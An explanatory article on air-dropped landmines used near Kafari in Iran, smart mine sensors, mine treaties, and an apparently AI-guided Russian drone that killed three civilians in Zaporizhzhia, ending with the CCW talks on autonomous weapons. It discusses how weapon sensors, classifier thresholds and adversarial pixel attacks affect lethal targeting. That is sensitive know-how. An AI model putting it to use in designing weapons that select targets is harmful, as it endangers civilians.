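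Lascaris saw four mines. Amael Kotlarski, a Janes specialist whom Bellingcat consulted, says the Air Force version of the bomb normally carries 72 anti-tank and 22 anti-personnel mines. If one such bomb opened over Kafari, it left roughly one anti-tank mine per 1,800 square metres, or about four per football pitch, and nobody had photographed most of them. The pictures show no anti-personnel mines. Kotlarski suggests that people may not have found them yet, or that the Americans loaded only anti-tank mines to reduce the risk to civilians.

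On 3 April Human Rights Watch sent the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 13 questions. Its *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026) asks whether American forces used Gator, what they did to keep it out of populated areas and whether they warned civilians. Human Rights Watch asked for answers by 17 April, and nobody seems to have published a reply.

### What self-destruction can prevent

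OSINTukraine writes that the mines on the Kovel–Kyiv line "self-deactivate" after several days, whereas 112.ua writes that they self-destruct. A self-deactivating mine stays on the ground but should stop working when a part it needs, usually the battery, runs out. The difference matters to railway workers because a self-destructing mine blows itself up after a set time, and that is when it is most dangerous to bystanders.

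Published failure rates differ partly because they measure different things. Amended Protocol II allows up to 10% of scattered anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and up to one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days, once back-up deactivation has taken effect. The Pentagon claims a much lower rate for its own mines, which ABC News (2020) reports as a 6-in-a-million chance that a mine is still active after the set time.

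The largest known field test was the 1991 Gulf War. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in that war. A contractor clearing one part of the battlefield in Kuwait found nearly 2,000 that had not exploded. The table applies each standard to 118,000 mines.

| Basis | Unexploded mines among 118,000 | Mines still able to work |
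|---|---|---|
| Limits in Amended Protocol II | Up to 11,800 after 30 days | Up to 118 after 120 days |
| Pentagon's claimed rate | Not stated | Fewer than one |
| Found in one part of Kuwait | Nearly 2,000 | Unknown |

The finds in Kuwait imply that at least 1.7% of the mines failed to explode. This doesn't disprove the Pentagon's figure, because many of the 2,000 may have had dead batteries. But a clearance worker cannot see whether a battery is dead, and a farmer who finds a mine in a field has to leave the field alone. The number of unexploded mines therefore matters almost as much to the people who live there as the number that still work. The same problem arose with the CBU-105's unarmed skeets in Yemen.

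A self-destruct timer prevents most of the harm that pressure mines cause decades after they are laid, but it would not have helped the man at Kafari. Bellingcat reports that the mines arrived overnight, and Iranian media were already reporting deaths the next day. The BLU-91/B becomes active within minutes and is set to self-destruct after anywhere from hours to about two weeks. Until then, it can kill anyone who drives by or picks it up.

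Self-destruction can also kill or injure people nearby. If one bomb scattered 72 anti-tank mines over Kafari and every mine worked perfectly, the village would have had 72 explosions within about two weeks, at times nobody there could predict. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned in CBS News's report that a mine could "spontaneously detonate" beside somebody who didn't know it was there. He also said the effects on communities often last many years. For Gator mines, those long-term effects depend on how many fail, but the mines are dangerous in the first two weeks even if none do.

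### Whether a smarter mine would spare civilians

Some mines combine several sensors to target vehicles more selectively. The Russian PTKM-1R, which Ukrainian forces have encountered since 2022, detects ground vibration and sound, then launches a charge that attacks a vehicle from above. According to published descriptions, it classifies vehicles from these readings. The American Hornet, from the 1990s, worked similarly.

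The claim is partly plausible. A tank's tracks and engine shake the ground differently from a bus, so a good classifier could spare many of the buses that a pressure mine would destroy. But no one has published an independent test of the PTKM-1R on civilian traffic or a count of what it has hit in Ukraine. How often it would fire at a tractor, bulldozer or tracked excavator is unknown.

Extra sensors can make a mine more or less selective, depending on how it combines them. Suppose each of two sensors wrongly registers a target on 2% of tractor passes, and their errors are independent. If the mine fires only when both register a target, it fires on 0.04% of passes. If it fires when either one does, it fires on almost 4%. The skeets in the CBU-105 required both a heat match and a shape match. The additional handling sensors on some PTM-3s are closer to the second case, since they add another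 way to set off the mine. In practice, the errors are seldom independent, because a heavy diesel tractor may both sound and shake the ground like a military vehicle.

Even a low false alarm rate may protect people only briefly, because a mine waits while traffic passes and needs to be wrong only once. Suppose that a smart mine fires at one civilian vehicle in 200, and consider only civilian traffic:

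| Place | Civilian passes | Chance of hitting a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Main road, 200 vehicles a day | 200 in one day | 63% |
| Farm track, one tractor twice a day | 60 in 30 days | 26% |

On the main road, the mine would probably hit a civilian within a day, even though its classifier is right 99.5% of the time. A mine that fired at every vehicle would hit the first one, so the classifier delays the harm slightly. On the farm track, the classifier and a 30-day limit together would substantially reduce the farmer's risk of being hit during the month, but only to about one in four, which few farmers would accept.

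Even a mine that recognised vehicle types perfectly would endanger some civilians. Ukrainian police evacuate people from front-line towns in armoured vehicles, which a mine designed to recognise armour would treat as targets. At Kafari, the likely targets were missile lorries and perhaps excavators. A mine that ignored every lorry and excavator that civilians might drive would have been useless against them, so whoever chose the targets accepted that civilian vehicles could also set off the mines.

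### The dispute over sensitive fuzes

The Mine Ban Treaty covers mines designed to explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It excludes mines designed to be set off by vehicles, even if they have an anti-handling device. The treaty defines this as a device that activates when somebody tries to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it.

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC stress the word "intentionally", arguing that a mine counts as anti-personnel, whatever its maker calls it, if an innocent act such as brushing against it can set it off. Their reading fits the treaty's purpose better than that of several governments, including the French and British, which have replied that the treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines at all. A mine that a child can set off is just as dangerous to the child if it is labelled "anti-vehicle". But their reading doesn't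 settle a case like Kafari, where, if the local reports are right, the man moved the object on purpose but may not have known that it was a mine. The treaty would not have bound the United States in any case, because it never joined.

The main rules on anti-vehicle mines are in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, but Iran is not. The protocol requires effective advance warning when scattered mines may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Scattered anti-personnel mines must destroy themselves and have a back-up in case that fails, but scattered anti-vehicle mines need these features only "to the extent feasible". The protocol also does not require these anti-vehicle mines to be detectable with ordinary metal detectors.

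In 2001 the United States and Denmark proposed a new protocol to close these gaps. About 30 countries came to support its core requirements, that every anti-vehicle mine be detectable and that scattered ones have a limited life. The ICRC supported both and also wanted fuzes that a person could not set off by accident. Human Rights Watch pressed for a ban on sensitive fuzes, such as tripwires and tilt rods, which a person can set off by walking into them.

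Russia, China and Pakistan were among the states that resisted. Countries with long land borders argued that they needed mines that lasted, that replacing their stocks would cost too much and that the existing rules were enough. The cost argument has some force for a poor country, but applies much less to new mines. Many armies also considered magnetic fuzes more selective than tripwires, with some reason, because a person walking past usually carries much less steel than a car. That difference does not protect someone who picks the mine up.

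The CCW works by consensus, so a few objectors were enough to block the proposal. The talks ended without a protocol in November 2006, and about two dozen countries, including the United States, declared that they would follow similar rules voluntarily. Experts met again in 2012 without producing a treaty. The proposal would still have allowed the BLU-91/B, because that mine has a metal body and destroys itself. If Russia had agreed to it, the proposal might have done more about mines like the PTM-3, which Ukraine's police describe as plastic-cased and hard to detect.

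Since then, governments have loosened the rules on anti-personnel mines instead of tightening those on anti-vehicle mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow in early 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Ukraine said in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, but the other members rejected this because the treaty does not allow suspension.

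### American policy since December 2025

On 2 December 2025 Hegseth cancelled the Biden administration's restrictions on anti-personnel mines and issued an interim policy covering both anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines. The Pentagon's memorandum (Department of War, 2025) argues that mines slow an attacker, steer him towards concentrated American fire and reduce the number of soldiers needed. It removes all explicit geographical limits. Regional commanders may approve the use of mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and inform the secretary afterwards.

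The policy also keeps some protections that go beyond the treaty. Every activated mine, including anti-vehicle mines, must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and to deactivate if that fails. It also commits American forces to Amended Protocol II's rules on precautions, warnings, records and clearance. According to the memorandum, mines that reliably expire "appropriately mitigate humanitarian risks". That is reasonable for the years after a war, but it doesn't address the first days, when the deaths at Kafari reportedly happened.

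Hegseth ordered officials to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, by 2 March 2026. None seems to be public, so the interim rules probably still applied when the mines fell on Kafari three weeks later. Those rules did not outright forbid using Gator near Shiraz. Whether its use complied depends on facts that only the American government can show, such as what the commander knew about the village, whether the bomb opened where he intended and why any warning was impossible. The public warnings quoted in the news reports came from Iranian state media after people had found the mines.

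The memorandum also allows the services to buy systems that soldiers can switch on remotely when a threat approaches and switch off when it has passed. On a road near a missile base, an operator watching by drone could leave such a mine off while villagers drove to work and switch it on when a launcher appeared. This would probably spare more civilians than a better magnetic sensor, if somebody was watching and the mine did not react to being picked up while it was off. Such a mine would also cost more and need a radio link that worked throughout the war, which would be hard to maintain with a mine dropped by aircraft behind enemy lines.

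## The AI-guided drone at a Zaporizhzhia petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. It killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone carried software that had apparently learned from images what to attack, whereas a magnetic mine reacts to one measurement that its designers chose. The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

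### What went wrong on 6 July

The drone was a Molniya, a model that looks like a large toy aeroplane. Ukrainian officials and drone experts described the attack to Kramer roughly as follows:

1. Before launch, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station.
2. On the way, it compared what its camera saw with stored images of the terrain to stay on course.
3. Near the station, its software was supposed to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.
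4. The drone failed to get round a building, hit the wall and exploded. Bubynets was running away.

Nothing in this account suggests that the software mistook the three people for soldiers, or that it detected them at all. The people who sent an armed drone to a petrol station had already put them in danger. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, although it can become a military objective if it fuels army vehicles. No one has published evidence that this one did. Local air defence officials say that Russia has tested such drones in the city against pumps and propane tanks, and also against military recruitment centres, which are much easier to justify as targets.

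The drone's own failure seems to have been in steering. It may have recognised the propane tanks and flown straight at them with a building in the way, or it may never have found them. If it had worked as intended, it would have blown up the tanks at a petrol station with people nearby, and might have killed more people.

If the officials are right that the drone had no link to an operator, nobody could have stopped the attack after launch. But "guided entirely by AI" overstates the software's role, because the operators chose the station, whereas a soldier who lays a mine doesn't know which vehicle will set it off. The tanks at a single petrol station might even count as a specific group of targets selected by an operator, which would make the drone only semi-autonomous under the US definition.

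### How strong the evidence of autonomy is

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the independent Russian news site's summary of the investigation, lists the evidence. The table adds who vouches for each item and what else could explain it.

| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Ukrainian officials | Nobody was steering by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would also be silent |
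| Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer | Ukrainian officials, and Nvidia from photographs | The drone could process images on board, for navigation or for targeting |
| Stored images of the terrain | Ukrainian officials | It could navigate by landmarks, which doesn't require choosing a target |
| Code listing the types of target | Ukrainian officials | It could choose a target by itself |

Only the code is direct evidence of who chose the target. Investigators could read it because the computer's contents were not encrypted, but Kramer relies on the officials who examined it, so outsiders have to trust their reading. Nvidia's confirmation is independent but covers only the make of the computer. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile in August, so finding the module in a weapon doesn't show what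 it was used for.

There is also some doubt about which drone the investigators examined. Kramer writes of the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", while The Insider says that experts found the computers in the wreckage of other drones. Reporters saw the remains of two Molniyas that had not exploded, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukraine had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna, before 6 July. Russia was likely testing drones that choose their own targets, and it is fairly likely that this was one of them. It is much less certain that the software had chosen a target before the drone hit the wall.

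Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports a Russian reply. Nvidia told the New York Times that the computer is a consumer product for "students, developers and startups". The company said it doesn't sell the computer in Russia, but that resellers offer it widely.

Nobody has published a count of these drones either. The day after the strike, the radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov said in an interview that Russia was using AI on ordinary Molniyas "on all fronts", according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). In the same interview, he said that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, but he didn't say how many of those carry AI. Two days later, the head of the Zaporizhzhia region announced the first confirmed interception of the AI version, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). That makes it doubtful that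 many of the 30,000 carried AI.

Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Soldiers had probably died this way before. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two combatants. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Avoiding civilian deaths with such a weapon depends on there being no civilians in the area, much as it does with a sentry gun in the Korean DMZ. A United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* and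 Rešlová's legal case study, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, both leave open whether the drones chose those targets themselves.

### How software learns a target profile

The designer of a pressure mine writes the target profile as a rule, such as "heavier than 150 kilograms", and anyone can work out what else weighs that much. In learned recognition, the target profile is a set of numbers inside the software, often millions of them, that nobody writes by hand. Developers collect thousands of images, label what each one shows, and have the software guess the labels. After each batch of guesses, a training procedure adjusts the numbers so that the next guesses come closer to the labels.

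People can't tell from those numbers what will match, so they have to test the software. It may also have learned something its developers never intended. If most of the training pictures of military lorries show them on muddy tracks, the software may treat mud as a sign that a lorry is military.

In use, the software gives each object it finds a confidence between 0 and 1 for each category it knows, and the weapon acts only above a set threshold. One common way to calculate the confidence is

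confidence in category i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

where s₁ to sₙ are raw scores for how well the object fits each of the n categories. Suppose that the categories are military lorry, civilian lorry and car, and that an object scores 3, 1 and 0. The software is then 84% confident that it is a military lorry. A combine harvester fits all three categories badly and scores −4, −6 and −7. But the formula depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same as before, so the software is again 84% confident that it has found a military lorry.

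Many systems add a category for "none of these" or score each category separately. This helps only if the training images included enough objects that were not targets. A high confidence score means that the object resembles one category more than the others, and is not the probability that the software is right.

Raising the threshold reduces mistakes, but the software then misses more real targets. In this invented example, the software surveys 10 military and 200 civilian lorries.

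| Threshold | Military lorries accepted | Civilian lorries accepted | Civilian share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 12 | 57% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 4 | 1 | 20% |

A commander who worries about civilians would choose the strictest setting and accept that most of the military lorries will escape, while one who has few drones and wants results has a reason to choose the loosest. Someone must also decide what the drone does if nothing passes the threshold before its battery runs out. It could crash in an empty field, or it could dive at the best match so far, which would make the threshold almost meaningless. Nobody has published which rule the Molniya follows or what threshold it uses.

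Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Software of that kind normally stops learning before launch and produces the same output whenever it receives the same image. It is still unpredictable, because in a real city it keeps receiving images that nobody tested it on. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a legal scholar, argues that nobody can fully predict weapons with machine learning because they adapt in real time, but this drone doesn't seem to have done so.

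A virtual reality simulator can produce any number of labelled training pictures of petrol stations, from every angle, without anyone flying over one. But smoke, parked vans, people running and a building on the line of approach will be missing unless the simulator's makers thought to add them.

### Tests on unfamiliar images

Researchers have measured how much worse this kind of software performs when conditions change, though mostly on civilian tasks and with models that are now several years old. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues tested standard detectors that had been trained on clear photographs and street scenes. They degraded the test images in 15 ways, including motion blur, fog and snow, each at five strengths. On average, the detectors kept 30% to 60% of their normal accuracy score. Training them on additional pictures repainted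 in the style of artworks recovered part of the loss, probably because it made the detectors rely less on fine texture.

The score in that experiment combines objects the detector missed with objects it labelled wrongly, but these errors affect civilians very differently. A drone that misses every lorry on the road in fog is no danger to the civilian drivers, but it may attack a bus that it mistakes for a troop carrier.

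A change of place can reduce recognition accuracy as much as bad weather can. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona, tested software trained to name the animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. The software got about one picture in five wrong at the sites where it had trained and about two in five wrong at new sites, although the species were the same. It had partly learned the backgrounds. A weapon trained on one region's roads and petrol stations could have the same trouble in the next region, and good test results from the first region would not reveal the problem.

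Critics of autonomous weapons often cite a more startling result, that changing a single pixel can alter what a system recognises. The security analyst Zachary Kallenborn, quoted in Rešlová's case study, made this point and said that such software might misclassify a child as a soldier. The best-known experiment of this sort is *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2019), which fooled a classifier on about two-thirds of a set of tiny images. But the attack searched each image for the most damaging pixel, so it doesn't show how often accidental flaws, such as dust on a lens, would cause errors. The wildlife cameras are better evidence of that.

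A drone's own motion blurs its camera images. If it flies at 25 metres per second and each exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, objects passing to the side smear by 25 centimetres, about half the width of a person. A person far away also covers very few pixels, as with the cameras on the Korean sentry guns. The drone gets a better view as it approaches, but it has less time to turn away.

Newer and larger models would probably do better in all these tests, but a drone can't always use the best model because it has to run its software several times a second on a small computer. The Molniya's software has no public test results, so it's impossible to say how often it would mistake a water tank for a propane tank, or whether it would detect people standing beside either.

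### Whether such weapons could spare civilians

Some experts even say that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons. According to Kramer, they reason that a weapon that uses sensors to check its target before striking, even if it is sometimes wrong, is safer than a shell or unguided bomb that hits whatever happens to be there. One such weapon is the sensor-fuzed shell, which American commanders in Iraq preferred to massed artillery fire.

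Christof Heyns, then a United Nations special rapporteur on unlawful killings, set out a legal version of the argument in a 2013 report, which Rešlová's case study excerpts. Supporters of these weapons told critics to compare the weapons with the people who would otherwise make the decisions, "which is not always a very high standard". Heyns added that armies might even have a duty to use a machine if it could be programmed to obey the law better than people do.

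The comparison itself is hard to disagree with, but it is difficult to decide what the drone replaces. At Zaporizhzhia the alternatives were probably a drone flying to fixed coordinates or one with a human pilot. The AI drone may well be more accurate than one flying to fixed coordinates, but hitting a petrol station's propane tanks more accurately does not protect the people buying petrol. A pilot watching through the camera could have seen Bubynets and turned away, or could have decided to hit her.

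Civilian deaths also depend on the number of attacks. If AI drones killed half as many civilians per attack as the weapons they replaced, but an army attacked three times as often because drones are cheap and put no pilots at risk, civilian deaths would rise by half. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that promoters of new weapons often promise more humane war, but today's most technologically advanced conflicts have instead brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This shows that precision alone doesn't make an army careful, though it doesn't prove that precise weapons are worse, since the devastation might have been greater without them.

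The most promising design would break off an attack when it detected people near the target or could not reliably identify what was there. That might have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia, but only if the software could recognise them in time and the user had wanted it to break off. UNIDIR, the United Nations disarmament research institute, warned that the first users of such weapons would be those willing to try "highly imperfect" ones with little concern for the harm, a description that fits the testing of an experimental drone on a city's petrol stations.

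Castellanos-Jankiewicz's main objection about blame is that it is unclear who intended the three deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and criminal law usually requires intent. Others reply that whoever launches a weapon remains responsible for what it does. The reply seems stronger in this case, because on Kramer's account the operators selected a particular station as well as a category. Someone who knowingly sends an armed drone to attack a civilian petrol station has attacked a civilian object, even if the software selects which tank to hit. The objection is stronger when a drone searches a wide area for anything resembling a military lorry and finds a farmer's lorry.

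He also argues that nobody can verify afterwards what a drone without a radio link saw or targeted. The computers in Zaporizhzhia were a partial exception, because they preserved the terrain images and the list of target types. Investigators would have learned much less from an encrypted computer.

### The limits that the ICRC wants

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict. It would limit other autonomous weapons by type of target, place, duration, scale and situation. The table applies these proposals to the strike of 6 July. Some details of the proposals come from a 2021 ICRC statement in Rešlová's case study.

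| Proposed rule | Would it have forbidden the strike? |
|---|---|
| No weapons that target people | No, because the target was probably a set of tanks |
| No weapons with unpredictable effects | Perhaps, depending on test results that only the developers have |
| Only objects that are military by nature | Yes |
| Limits on area and duration | Probably not, since the drone was making a short flight to one site |
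| Use only where there are no civilians | Yes |
| A supervisor who can intervene and switch the weapon off | Yes, if the drone had no link to an operator |

The best-known proposal, a ban on targeting people, would not have covered the best-known civilian deaths, but the ICRC's rule would have, because it restricts targets to objects that are military by nature. Existing law already forbids attacks on a petrol station that has no military use, but Russia could claim that this one fuelled army lorries, and outsiders would struggle to check. That claim would make no difference under the ICRC's rule, because a petrol station that serves an army is a military objective only by use, not by nature.

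The ban on targeting people addresses other dangers. In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC says weapons that target people would risk hitting civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers, in almost any realistic battle it can imagine. It also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

Neither proposal was in the text that governments were then discussing. The ICRC complained that the draft did not ban targeting people and had dropped the December 2025 version's restriction to objects military by nature. It still thought the draft good enough to start negotiations, because the draft prohibited weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit, and required human judgement and control. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, without prejudging whether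 the rules would be binding. Campaigners said that the report still did not go far enough on weapons that strike people, and that the United States, Russia and their allies had pushed to weaken it (World Radio Switzerland, *New global accord close to being finalised*).

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The 128 member states of the CCW met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with that text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. The CCW decides by consensus, so this majority was not enough.

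Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States and Russia among the opponents. The United States preferred voluntary norms to an immediate treaty. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that human control was the priority for many delegations but said Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

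Russia's legal argument is partly right. The rules on distinction and precautions apply to an AI-guided drone as they do to a rifle, and they already made the attack unlawful if the petrol station was purely civilian. But they don't specify how predictable a learned target profile must be, or whether anyone must be able to recall the weapon, so states can disagree about both until a text settles them.

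Early on 21 November, the conference agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expects the work to sort out which weapons the law forbids and which it only regulates. A Swiss foreign ministry statement, reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), called the decision a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down".

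Once the expert group has a draft, it will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and any member can still block the choice. Supporters of binding rules could instead write a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did with cluster munitions. Russia and the United States could not then block the ban on targeting people, but neither joined the cluster munitions treaty and neither would be likely to join this one.
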